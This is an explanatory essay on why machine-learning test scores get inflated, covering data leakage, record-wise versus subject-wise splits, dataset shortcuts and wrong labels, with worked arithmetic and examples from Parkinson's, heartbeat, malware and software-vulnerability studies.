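# Why research teams keep using flawed datasets when better evaluation lowers their scores

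## What a test score is supposed to measure

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a person wrote. In applied work, the rule might tell an infected blood cell from a healthy one, or a malicious app from a harmless one. The finished program is called a model, and the usual evidence that it works is a test score, which the research team computes on examples it held back during training. Some datasets, and some customary ways of dividing them, make this score higher than it would be in actual use. Researchers have documented many of these flaws, often along with a fix, yet other teams have kept using the flawed versions. What counts as a flaw, however, depends on what the team wants the score to measure.

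### Training cases and test cases

A dataset of this sort is a collection of cases. Each case has features, which are measurements such as a patient's age or the brightness of each pixel, and a label, which is the right answer ("infected", "healthy"). The team divides the cases into parts, and this division is called the split. On the training set, a learning procedure adjusts the model until its answers fit the labels. Often the team then compares several versions of the model on a validation set and picks one. Finally, the team runs the model on the test set with the labels hidden and counts the errors. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) points out that the team must not use the test set before this last step, or the score will no longer accurately measure performance on unseen data.

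A model can do perfectly on its training cases by memorising them, so only the held-back cases count. The team wants to know the expected error, the model's average error over an unlimited supply of new cases, but can measure only the empirical error, the average over the held-back test set. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), the empirical error is a sound estimate of the expected error if the test cases played no part in building or choosing the model, if they are independent draws from the same source as the new cases, and if there are enough of them. The score then supports a claim about further cases from that source and a ranking of models on that one problem. A claim about another hospital or a later year needs an extra assumption and some evidence for it.

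A research team has to ask what a new case will look like in use. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) examines this question for phones and wearable sensors, which produce many records per person. A model that will diagnose new people needs a subject-wise split, which puts all of a person's records in either the training set or the test set. A record-wise split shuffles records regardless of whose they are, so one person's records can end up in both sets. If the model will instead follow a known patient over time, the team can properly train on that patient's earlier records and test on the later ones.

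Their toy example has four people, two healthy and two with Parkinson's disease, and the only feature is walking speed. The healthy pair walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, the patients at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide here, since one healthy person is slower than one of the patients, and a subject-wise test gives an accuracy of roughly 50%. If each person instead has ten records and the split is record-wise, the model can classify one record at 0.4 by drawing on nine others at exactly 0.4, all labelled healthy. It gets every case right by recognising the person, which is easy, but the score is reported as accuracy in recognising the disease.

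The referees of that paper thought its lesson could become a fixed rule, and they published a reply, *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). In it, Little argued that a subject-wise split, which leaves whole people out of training, can remove part of the pattern that the model needs and make the score too low. Such a split also doesn't help if all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, because the model can still detect age. Varoquaux agreed with Saeb and colleagues on the central point that a method for diagnosing new patients has to be tested on new patients. That seems right, but Little's warning also holds, because a clean evaluation, meaning a test from which someone has removed a known flaw, may still contain others.

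### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Model answers "ill" | Model answers "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really ill | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Really healthy | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, here (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. A program that answered "healthy" every time would score higher, at 90%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, 80 out of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of ill people the model detects, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score combines precision and recall into a single figure, twice their product divided by their sum. It is 0.59 here, and it falls towards zero if either precision or recall does.

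Most models output a number for each person, and the team picks a threshold above which the answer is "ill". Moving the threshold changes every count in the table. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. The 100 ill people and the 900 healthy ones form 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the ill person has the higher number, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

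AUC can make a model look better than it is when the condition is rare. If there were 10,000 healthy people instead of 900, and the model still raised false alarms for a tenth of them, AUC and recall would not change, but precision would fall to about 7%. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, make this point about attack detection, where attacks are rare and analysts have to investigate every alarm.

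### Benchmarks and the best result so far

A score is more informative when compared with other scores. In the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, began giving its grant holders common problems with shared data and a hidden test, to find out whether the artificial intelligence work it funded was making progress. Modern benchmarks developed from this practice. Freiesleben and Zezulka list a benchmark's parts as something to predict, a dataset with a standard split, a measure of performance and a public ranking. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that "anything goes on the training set", and that competitors are then ranked on the test set.

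A baseline is an existing or simple method that a new one should beat, such as the program that always answers "healthy". The state of the art is the best result yet published on the benchmark. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the case for a new machine learning method rests largely on beating the state of the art. That comparison is fair only if the new and old scores come from the same test.

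Organised competitions keep the test labels away from the competitors, but most scientists who use machine learning hold the whole dataset from the start, split it themselves and report the score. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, see this access as a frequent source of error.

### Overlap, shortcuts and wrong labels

None of the measures above can reveal a bad test set, because they are all calculated from the cases and labels it contains. A dataset is flawed if its contents, labels or usual split produce scores that misstate how well a method performs in its intended use. Inflation is a method's score under the flawed evaluation minus its score under the clean one.

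The most familiar flaw is overlap between test cases and training cases. The same image may appear on both sides of the split, or the two sides may hold different images of one patient. Sometimes the team creates the overlap by copying rare cases to balance the dataset before splitting it, so that copies end up on both sides. Overlap is a form of data leakage, in which a model is trained or selected using information that would not be available in real use. Leakage can also happen with no shared records. A malware detector has to catch next year's programs, so a team that trains it on a mixture of old and new samples and tests it on old ones is using training data that would not yet exist in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of blood-pressure drugs.

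A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the real task. Shortcuts come from the way people collected the data. In an example from Arp and colleagues, most of the attacks in a network dataset come from one region of the internet, so a model can learn the addresses and nothing about attacks. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) surveys tests of language understanding in which models do well on incomplete questions that a person could only guess at. Splitting the data differently does not help, because the training and test sets still contain the same shortcut. For a clean evaluation, a team has to find and remove the shortcut or collect other data, which is usually much more work than changing the split.

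The labels may also be wrong. Security researchers often take theirs from VirusTotal, a service that gathers verdicts on suspicious files, and those verdicts are not always consistent. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, allows only one label per picture even when the picture contains several objects, so a model can correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. Random mistakes in the test labels tend to lower a good model's score, but consistent mistakes can raise it, since the model can learn the same mistakes from the training labels. Dropping the doubtful cases from the test doesn't solve the problem either. In one autism study that Kapoor and Narayanan discuss, leaving out the borderline cases removed those that are often hardest to diagnose.

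People call all of these flaws "bias". Suresh and Guttag complain that the term "biased data" covers too many different problems to help fix any of them. Here "bias" means what Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) call "risk of bias" in *PROBAST+AI*, a tool for appraising medical prediction studies: the potential for systematic error in the measured performance, in either direction. They distinguish this from algorithmic bias, in which a model benefits or disadvantages some groups without a justified reason. The two can occur together. If a test set contains few women and the model does badly on women, the overall score will be too high for a mixed population, and the model will disadvantage women. But duplicate images can inflate a score without any group being disadvantaged.

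### How many papers have the problem

Kapoor and Narayanan made the best-known attempt to count affected papers. In 2023 they reported leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields, from medicine to computer security. They define leakage broadly, including some shortcuts and unrepresentative test sets. Their running list on the Princeton University website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had reached 648 papers in 30 fields when they last updated the table in May 2024.

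Kapoor and Narayanan compiled their list from reviews in which specialists had already found errors in their own field, rather than checking a sample of the literature themselves. They started with 22 reviews, had 41 by 2024, and added up the affected papers. A field that nobody has checked adds nothing to the total, while a single review can raise it substantially. One review of legal prediction studies accounts for 156 of the 648 papers. Most of the reviewers also read only the articles and not the code, which may contain further errors. For these reasons, Kapoor and Narayanan fairly call their figure a lower bound.

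It is much harder to estimate from the list what share of papers have a problem. Twenty of the 41 reviews state how many papers they examined, and in 11 of those more than half the papers had a problem. The share ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of brain imaging to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. But reviewers probably look where they already suspect problems. Being on the list also doesn't mean that the inflation was large. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, planted different kinds of leakage in 2,047 datasets and found that some kinds hardly change the score.

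A newer count is available only in outline. Jerdee (2025), in *The Hunt for Data Leakage Reviews*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis that Narayanan advised, used language models to narrow 5 million papers to 1,000 and reported doubling the number of papers known to have leakage. If the starting point was the list's 648, the new total is about 1,300. The older figure remains in use, and Roth cited it in May 2026. Recent reviews of single fields also find widespread problems. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 articles on diagnosis from brain-wave recordings and identifies leakage in 61 of them. In *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, only 2 of 44 studies met all three of the reviewers' conditions for a credible score.

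Kapoor and Narayanan also checked one field themselves. They found 12 papers on predicting civil war that came with complete code and data, and 4 of them had leakage. Those same 4 were the only ones to claim that complex models could beat the baseline, a decades-old statistical method called logistic regression. Correcting the errors almost eliminated the advantage. Accidental leaks would also tend to favor complex models, which pick up spurious patterns more readily than simple ones, so the result doesn't imply that the researchers picked the method that made them look good.

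Many of these errors may come from ignorance. In a later essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the two researchers write that people could avoid the vast majority of them if they knew what to look for. Ignorance explains some cases less well. A public collection of 27,558 blood-cell images for malaria detection comes from about 200 patients' slides, and every filename contains the slide's identifier. Putting all the cells from a slide in either the training set or the test set takes no new data and very little programming. Yet according to *MalariaNet*, a study of a small malaria detector, teams still customarily shuffle the individual cells, and the first version of that study did the same.

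## How overlap between training and test data raises scores

When a team randomly assigns individual blood-cell images to training and test sets, most test cells come from a slide that also supplied training cells. They share a patient, a stain and a microscope with training images, so they may be easier for the model than cells from a new patient. The effect on the reported score depends on how many test cells have such a match and how much a match helps.

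### The arithmetic of overlap

Take a test set of N cases, and let m be the share with a close match in the training set, such as a copy of the same image or another record from the same person. If the model is right on a share a of the matched cases and a share b of the unmatched ones, it gives m × a × N + (1 − m) × b × N right answers in total. Dividing by N gives the accuracy:

score = m × a + (1 − m) × b

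Suppose 70% of the test cases have a match in the training data, and the model gets 99% of those right but only 80% of the others. The reported accuracy is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.933. If the team removes the matched cases from the test, accuracy drops to 0.80. The overlap inflated the score by m × (a − b), where m is the share of test cases with a match, a is the accuracy on those cases, and b is the accuracy on the rest. Here that is 0.7 × 0.19 = 0.133.

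Overlap can change how models rank, because some memorise better than others. Suppose model A gets 99% of matched cases and 78% of unmatched cases right, while model B gets 95% and 84%. With m still at 0.7, A scores 92.7% and B scores 91.7%, so A leads by one point, although B leads by six on the clean test. With these numbers, A scores higher whenever more than 60% of the test cases have a match.

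The formula is exact for accuracy and recall, which are averages over cases. AUC is an average over pairs of cases, and both, one or neither member of a pair can have a match, so the same reasoning applies but the sum has more terms. Treating b as the clean score also assumes that the unmatched cases are typical. If they are unusually hard, b will be too low.

With a record-wise split, m is usually close to 1. If 80% of the records go into training at random, a test record has no match only when all of that person's other records also land in the test set. This happens for a fifth of test records when each person has two records, and for about one in 3,000 when each has six. The reported score is then almost equal to a and contains almost no information about b.

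Researchers can count the overlap directly for some benchmarks. In *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this for models that answer questions about microscope slides of tumours. Most of the public slides come from one archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas, whose slide identifiers include a code for the patient. The training data for WSI-LLaVA, a widely used model, included 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark. In another benchmark, the training and test sets shared 83.1% of their patients.

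Zhang and colleagues then ran WSI-LLaVA and scored the two groups of patients separately. In the largest comparison, it got 65.9% right on 325 test items from patients in its training data and 62.1% on 58 items from other patients. With m at 0.85, the inflation is about 3 points. Because heavy overlap left only 58 unmatched items, the standard error of the gap is about 7 points, larger than the gap itself. Three other comparisons gave gaps of 3.4 to 7.5 points in the same direction, but they reuse some of the same items.

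### Which leaks matter most

Overlap is only one kind of data leakage, and two studies from 2026 introduced several kinds deliberately to compare their effects. Roth used 2,047 public datasets, all tables with a yes-or-no label, about half of which had fewer than 1,900 rows. On each dataset he ran a correct analysis, then repeated it with a single error added. Both runs split the data into the same five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four (five-fold cross-validation), so any change in AUC came from the error.

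Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made the same kind of paired comparison on a smaller scale. He tested five leaks on eight datasets with three types of model and five random splits, which gave 600 pairs.

| Leak | Study | Mean change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the features with test rows included | Roth | at most +0.005 |
| Scaling the features with test rows included | Sharma | 0.000 |
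| Filling in missing values with test rows included | Sharma | −0.001 |
| Copying a fifth of the test rows into the training set | Sharma | +0.015 |
| Choosing features with test labels included | Sharma | +0.019 |
| Replacing categories by their average label, test labels included | Sharma | +0.024 |
| Stopping training according to the test score | Roth | +0.008 |
| Trying several algorithms and reporting the best | Roth | +0.013 |
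| Choosing a model's configuration by its test score | Roth | +0.040 |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | Roth | +0.045 |

The leak that textbooks warn about most, scaling features with statistics that include test rows, is nearly harmless in these data. Scaling uses each feature's average and spread to put all features on a common range. A team should calculate both from the training rows alone, but an average over a thousand rows barely changes when some test rows are added, and it contains no labels. One chain of several such steps even lowered the AUC by 0.007, so a leak doesn't always raise the score.

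Choosing a model by its test score does more damage, because the choice favors versions that scored well by luck. Suppose ten versions of a model each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the team tests each on 200 cases. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The best of ten independent scores is on average about one and a half standard deviations above the true accuracy, so the team would report a little over 84%. With 5,000 test cases, it would report less than 81%. The real gain is smaller, because versions tested on the same cases tend to make the same mistakes. Roth found this pattern with random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that start a training run. The gain from picking the best seed had vanished by 5,000 rows. Choosing among configurations still raised the score at 100,000 rows, but he attributes that gain to real differences between the algorithms.

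The two studies' results on choosing features agree once the number of features is taken into account. Roth found almost no effect at usual sizes, but an average of +0.018 on 49 datasets with more than one feature for every ten rows. Sharma got his +0.019 after adding at least 150 columns of random noise to every dataset. With that many meaningless columns, some will fit the test labels by chance, and a selection step that has access to those labels will pick them.

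Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of its members. If the average includes a test row, that row's own label ends up in its features. Sharma used a random category that carried no information, so any gain had to come from the leak. In a follow-up with one type of model, AUC rose by 0.059 when a category had about two members and by 0.006 when it had fifty.

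The difference between models A and B appears again when the data contains duplicate rows. Duplicates raised the AUC of random forests, which combine many decision trees, by 0.026, but raised the AUC of logistic regression by only 0.007. Roth ranked six algorithms by how strongly duplicates affected them and found that single decision trees were affected the most.

None of the averages in the table is above 0.05, but the inflation can be much larger when every person contributes many records, because m is then close to 1. In Sharma's experiment, only a fifth of the test rows had a copy, so m was 0.2, and several of his datasets were so easy that a clean model already had an AUC of about 0.99. Roth's datasets mostly consist of unrelated rows, and he leaves open whether his ranking of leaks applies to images, text or repeated records of the same people.

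### The same people on both sides

Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026), in *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, measured the effect on three public Parkinson's disease datasets. The first has 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of them patients, and the task is to tell patients from healthy people. The AUC was 0.892 with a record-wise split and 0.693 with a subject-wise split. Both runs used the same model and number of folds, so the difference of 0.2 comes from the split.

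Their abstract gives a smaller drop, from 0.892 to 0.780, but those two runs also differed in the size of the test set and in how the model weighted the two groups. Even the better comparison is imprecise because the dataset has only eight healthy people, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 0.09 to 0.33. The voice data still contains some signal, since 0.693 is better than guessing.

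In the second dataset, 42 patients recorded their voices at home, about 140 times each, and the task is to predict how severe their symptoms are. The score is R², the share of the variation in severity that the model accounts for, where zero means no better than always predicting the average. The first model scored 0.105 with a record-wise split and −0.037 with a subject-wise split. A random forest did even worse on new patients, at −0.483, so the first model's simplicity doesn't explain its low score.

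The third dataset contains one blood sample from each of 59 people, so it has no repeated records. Each sample has 22,277 measurements of gene activity. Datta and Miranda Soberanis got an AUC of 0.998 when they used the whole dataset to pick the 50 measurements most strongly related to the diagnosis before splitting it, but 0.711 when they picked them within each training set. The same leak added about 0.02 in the two studies of tables, but it added 0.287 here, where there were hundreds of times as many measurements as people. Splitting the data by subject does not prevent it.

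The most extreme example comes from heartbeat classification. In *DeepArrhythmia*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained an existing neural network twice on the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, a standard collection of 48 heart recordings with about 109,000 labelled beats. They first split the beats at random between training and testing, then used separate patients for each. Recall on supraventricular ectopic beats, which are early beats that start above the heart's main pumping chambers, was 90.0% with the random split and 9.7% with separate patients. Recall on fusion beats, a rarer class, fell from 87.5% to 0.5%.

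Overall accuracy hides most of this. With the subject-wise split, the same network still labels about 84% of beats correctly, because nearly nine in ten of the test beats are normal. Part of the drop in recall may also come from a shortage of training examples. The database contains only 803 fusion beats, and if most of them come from a few patients, a subject-wise split can leave very few in the training set. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to leakage, but their experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

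The effect isn't always this large. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia detection from images, reports that one model's AUC was 0.920 when the images were split randomly and 0.880 when the training and test images came from different patients. A second model's AUC fell by the same amount. Both models used fixed image features. The researchers expect a network trained directly on the images to lose more, but they did not test this.

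Outside diagnosis, having the same person in the training and test data can improve scores even when recognising them doesn't reveal the label. Saeb and colleagues used phone sensor data from 30 people to train a model to identify six activities: sitting, standing, lying down, walking, climbing stairs and descending them. Everyone did all six, so recognising the person would not reveal the activity. Yet the error was about 2% with the record-wise split, compared with 7% to 9% for the subject-wise split with all 30 people. This is probably because people walk differently, and a model trained on someone's walk can label more of that person's walking correctly.

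Saeb and colleagues also looked for the effect in 62 papers on medical uses of phones and wearable sensors, 28 of which used record-wise splits. The median reported error was 5.6% in the record-wise papers and 13.0% in the subject-wise ones. The papers covered different diseases and devices, so this is weaker evidence than a paired experiment, but the difference is in the same direction.

### Can a subject-wise split make the score too low?

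All of these comparisons assume that the subject-wise score is more accurate. Little questioned that assumption in his 2017 reply to Saeb and colleagues. If he is right, the gap between the scores would come from subject-wise splits underestimating performance rather than the other splits overestimating it.

Saeb and colleagues simulated patients whose measurements combined an effect of the disease, a stable personal component and random variation from record to record. They then generated ten more people to measure the trained models' true error on new people. The subject-wise estimate was close to that error, while the record-wise estimate was far too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people increased from 4 to 32, because individuals are harder to tell apart in a larger group.

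Little instead assumed that every record is an independent draw from one pool, and that the person it belongs to is one more thing that varies between draws. Shuffling the records then produces training and test sets with the same make-up, which the theory of cross-validation requires. Splitting by person breaks this match because each person's values cluster in their own range. Little showed a feature from a Parkinson's voice dataset in which every person's values differed detectably from the rest. A model trained on such a split may underfit, failing to learn something it would have learned from the full data, and the split itself would then cause the higher subject-wise error.

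He advised trying both splits and treating a gap between their scores as a warning that the model is using a confound, a factor such as identity or age that is correlated with the disease. The team should then remove the confound itself.

The two sides make different assumptions about where the next case comes from. In Little's pool, the next record belongs to someone already in the dataset. But if the next patient is a stranger, the difference between known and unknown people is part of the task, and the test should include it. Saeb and colleagues argued along these lines in the same exchange with Little and Varoquaux. They wrote that with a small dataset and a record-wise split, one could diagnose Parkinson's from nose length, and that if others insisted on such tests, they would like a chance to "short the stocks of the resulting start-ups".

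Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, proposed a way to tell the two explanations apart with data. Their permutation test has these steps:

1. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, so that a healthy person may now count as ill, but give all of one person's records the same label.
2. Train the model again on the shuffled labels, test it and note the AUC.
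3. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the AUC on the real labels.

Shuffling the labels removes any disease pattern the model could find. With a record-wise split, though, the model can still link a test record to the person it came from and give it that person's label. If the typical AUC on shuffled labels is well above 0.5, the model is recognising people. The AUC on the real labels counts as evidence that the model detects the disease only if it is higher than the AUCs on shuffled labels.

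They applied the test to mPower, a study of Parkinson's disease that collected data through iPhones. They used data from 11 patients and 11 healthy people, all men and matched by age, with at least 100 records each. For voice recordings, the record-wise AUC was 0.952 with the real diagnoses, and the median was 0.954 with shuffled ones. Underfitting cannot explain such a high score on shuffled diagnoses.

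The results for finger tapping supported Little more. The model did detect the disease with a record-wise split (p = 0.014, where p is the share of shuffles that did at least as well as the real labels). With a subject-wise split, the evidence was weaker (p = 0.055) and varied more between splits, which the researchers took as a sign of some underfitting. The underfitting decreased considerably when they increased the number of people to 290. For voice, the model still could not detect the disease in new people when they increased the number to 240.

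Chaibub Neto and colleagues also simulated the kind of data Little had described, with independent records and a different average for each person. The simulation included no effect of disease, yet the record-wise AUC was 0.89. So a record-wise split isn't safe for diagnosis even when each person's records are independent. Little was right that underfitting happens, but it can't explain the whole gap, and Saeb and colleagues had the stronger argument for models meant for new patients.

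The voice feature in Little's example came from home recordings of 42 patients. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used the same recordings nine years later and got a subject-wise R² below zero. Underfitting may well have contributed, given so few patients, but for a new patient, predicting the average would still have worked about as well as using the model.

### What a subject-wise score can get wrong

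A lower score is not more accurate if the test doesn't match how the model will be used. A phone that adapts to its owner will have that owner's past data, so testing it on strangers would understate how well it recognises the owner's activities. As with a known patient, the model has to be trained on earlier records and tested on later ones. Shuffling the records would let it train on later records and predict earlier ones.

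A subject-wise score also depends on how many people the model was trained on. In the activity data, the error was 27% with only two people, one for training and one for testing. That is a fair figure for a model trained on one person, but it would badly understate the accuracy of a product trained on thousands. A team can check for this problem by training on increasing numbers of people and seeing whether the error is still falling.

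Chance also affects the score. The subject-wise AUC of 0.780 in the Parkinson's voice data came from a single way of dividing 32 people into five groups. Datta and Miranda Soberanis noticed that it could range from 0.76 to 0.81 depending on how the computer ordered people with equal numbers of recordings, so they repeated the split ten times for their main comparison. Varoquaux had warned in 2017 about the common practice of testing on one person at a time, and recommended test sets of 10% to 20% of the data.

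Chance can also raise a subject-wise score, especially if the team tries several models. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated studies of 40 people in which the ill and the healthy did not differ. The analysis chose among eight models, and no person's data appeared in both the training and test sets. With shuffled labels, one AUC in twenty was still above roughly 0.72.

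Alve therefore applies the permutation test to the whole analysis, repeating the search for the best model after every shuffle. When he shuffled the labels only after choosing the model, the test found a nonexistent effect in 24% of the simulated studies, when it should have been 5%. Repeating the search lowered this to 4%. These rates are rough because he ran at most 30 simulated studies per setting.

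He then applied the full test to two real datasets on depression. Wrist-movement data from 55 people gave an AUC of 0.928, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). Phone data from 38 students, 7 of whom had symptoms above the cutoff, gave an AUC of 0.636, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.17). The students supplied 1,938 week-long records, but the sample size for judging whether the model would work on another student was 38.

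## How collection artefacts and wrong labels distort scores

A subject-wise split does not remove shortcuts or wrong labels, which come from how a team gathered and labelled its cases. Computer security has many examples because researchers in the field often have to combine data from several sources.

### Malware from one store, harmless apps from another

A team that wants to train a malware detector for Android phones needs a large number of harmless apps and a good number of malicious ones. Many teams take them from AndroZoo, a research collection of more than 11 million apps from 18 sources, including the official Google Play store and several Chinese app markets. AndroZoo also records how many antivirus programs raise an alarm about each app. Arp and colleagues describe how a shortcut can arise from this collection without any obvious mistake:

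1. The team counts an app as malicious if, for example, at least ten antivirus programs flag it.
2. About 80% of all the apps come from Google Play, so most of the harmless ones do too. Among apps with ten or more alarms, about 70% come from Chinese markets.
3. Apps from different markets differ in ways that have nothing to do with malware, such as the web addresses they contain.
4. The learning procedure gives weight to any feature that separates the two groups, including these.
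5. The test set contains the same mixture, so the shortcut also works there and raises the score.

The shortcut stops working when someone uses the detector within a single store, where harmless and malicious apps have the same origin.

To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets, each containing the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese markets to one, and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They trained the same simple classifier on each dataset, using features from two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS.

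| | DREBIN, Chinese malware | DREBIN, Google Play malware | OPSEQS, Chinese malware | OPSEQS, Google Play malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.994 | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.968 | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.713 |
| Recall | 0.964 | 0.846 | 0.883 | 0.734 |
| F1 | 0.970 | 0.886 | 0.851 | 0.722 |

The address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards classifying an app as harmless, so the classifier had partly learned to recognise the Google Play store.

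With DREBIN's features, the classifier missed 36 of every 1,000 malicious apps in the mixed dataset and 154 in the Google Play one. Accuracy fell by only 1.4 points because ten of every eleven apps are harmless, so a program that calls every app harmless is 91% accurate. A team could therefore switch to the better dataset with little change in its reported accuracy, but if it reported recall, it would have to explain a drop of 12 points.

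Inflated scores may not explain all of that drop, because the two datasets contain different malware, and malicious apps that got past Google's checks may be harder to detect in any dataset. The scores on the Google Play dataset are still too high, because the experiment ignored the dates of the apps.

In another experiment, Arp and colleagues measured how much models rely on a shortcut and, separately, how much accuracy they lose when trained without it. The task was to identify a program's author from its style, using 1,632 files by 204 entrants in a Google programming contest. Most entrants pasted a personal template into their solutions, including code that the solution never used. When the researchers removed the unused code from the test files, the accuracy of two leading methods fell by 48%. When they also removed it from the training files and retrained the methods, accuracy fell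 by only 6% and 7%. A team that switched to the cleaned files would retrain its model, so the smaller drops are the better guide to how much its score would fall.

### Software vulnerabilities

Researchers have also trained models, such as the neural network VulDeePecker, to find security holes in source code. Arp and colleagues examined the 39,757 code snippets in VulDeePecker's public dataset that concern buffers, the blocks of memory that a faulty program can overrun. About 74% of the snippets are harmless, but some buffer sizes occur almost only in harmless code. Of the 116 buffers with a size of 32, 115 appeared in harmless code, as did 96 of the 100 with a size of 1,024.

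A model could use these sizes as a shortcut, but the evidence that VulDeePecker does so is indirect. Its preprocessing replaces numbers with placeholders, so the network can't distinguish a size of 32 from a size of 100. More convincing evidence comes from a much simpler model, a linear classifier that only checks which short runs of symbols occur in a snippet. At the same rate of false alarms, it found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. Their AUCs were almost equal. A model evidently doesn't need to follow a program's logic to do well on this dataset. But Arp and colleagues did not build a clean version, so the size of the inflation is unknown.

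Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, built a cleaner dataset, PrimeVul. The older datasets take their labels from commits, which are bundles of changes that programmers submit together. If a commit repairs a vulnerability, the usual rule is to label the old version of every function it changed as vulnerable. But programmers often tidy up nearby code in the same commit. In an earlier hand check that Ding and colleagues cite, only 25% of the sampled "vulnerable" functions in BigVul, a popular dataset, were actually vulnerable. The best of the four automatically labelled datasets reached 60%. In addition, 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data.

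For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues merged four older datasets and removed the copies. They labelled a function as vulnerable only if the commit changed no other function, or if the public vulnerability database identified it. In hand checks, the first rule was right 86% of the time and the second 92%. The team trained models on the oldest commits and tested them on the newest. The table gives F1 as a percentage for five language models trained on code.

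| Model | Trained and tested on BigVul | Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | Trained and tested on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | 68.3 | 3.1 | 18.1 |
| CodeGen2.5 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| UniXcoder | 65.5 | 1.9 | 21.4 |
| CodeT5 | 64.9 | 5.8 | 19.7 |
| CodeBERT | 62.9 | 4.5 | 20.9 |

StarCoder2's accuracy rose slightly, from 96.2% on BigVul to 97.1% on PrimeVul, even though its F1 collapsed. Only 2.7% of PrimeVul's test functions are vulnerable, so a program that labels every function safe would score higher, at 97.3%.

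The ranking of the five models also changed. StarCoder2 was the best on BigVul and the worst after retraining on PrimeVul, while CodeBERT, which is more than fifty times smaller, rose from last to second. The PrimeVul order might change if the experiment were repeated, because the retrained models are only about three points apart and the test set has 695 vulnerable functions. Still, there is no sign that the best model on the flawed dataset is the best on the cleaner one.

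StarCoder2's 50-point fall in F1 overstates the inflation, because F1 depends on how rare the positive cases are, and stricter labelling made vulnerable functions rarer. Ding and colleagues also report a measure without this problem, the share of vulnerabilities a model misses when it is allowed false alarms on at most 0.5% of harmless functions. By this measure, StarCoder2 missed 69% on BigVul and 90% on PrimeVul after retraining. The loss is still large, but the model was of little use on BigVul too. Because PrimeVul differs from BigVul in its labels, copies and dates, the experiment can't show how much each difference contributed to the fall.

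The study dates from 2024, so its poor scores don't reflect how well current AI performs. PrimeVul is still in use, for instance in *SecCodePRM* (2026), which trains a model to judge the security of code. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026) avoids the labelling problem by giving the model a real project's source code and requiring an input that makes the program crash, so nobody has to guess from a commit whether a bug is real. Claude Opus 4.8 found a bug in 60 of the 77 challenges. That figure isn't comparable with an F1 on PrimeVul, since every project contained at least one verified vulnerability, but it shows that a test with trustworthy answers can produce a high score.

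### Network attacks

Labels are even harder to get for network traffic. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, points out that experts struggle to verify labels, that detection tools contradict each other, and that even an infected computer sends some legitimate traffic. Private information in real traffic also limits sharing, so most public datasets contain traffic that researchers generated in a laboratory.

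Laboratory attacks can be too easy to detect. Arp and colleagues examined a two-hour recording of a small network during an attack by Mirai, a program that takes over internet-connected devices. All the normal traffic seems to stop when the attack begins. They tested a simple rule that raises an alarm when the number of packets in ten seconds is unusual. It detected 99.6% of the attack traffic, while Kitsune, a system of neural networks that uses 115 features per packet, detected 88.2% at the same limit on false alarms. The rule would probably fail on a real network, where an attack is a tiny part of the traffic.

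CIC-IDS2017, still one of the most used datasets in this field, contains five days of such traffic. Each record is a flow, which summarises one exchange between two machines by its length, number of packets and similar measurements. Zaro (2026) recounts how the dataset was corrected in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*. Engelen and colleagues found systematic errors in the labels and in the way software had assembled packets into flows, and they released corrected data. Liu and colleagues later published an improved version that marks some flows as only attempted attacks, which they recommend counting as harmless.

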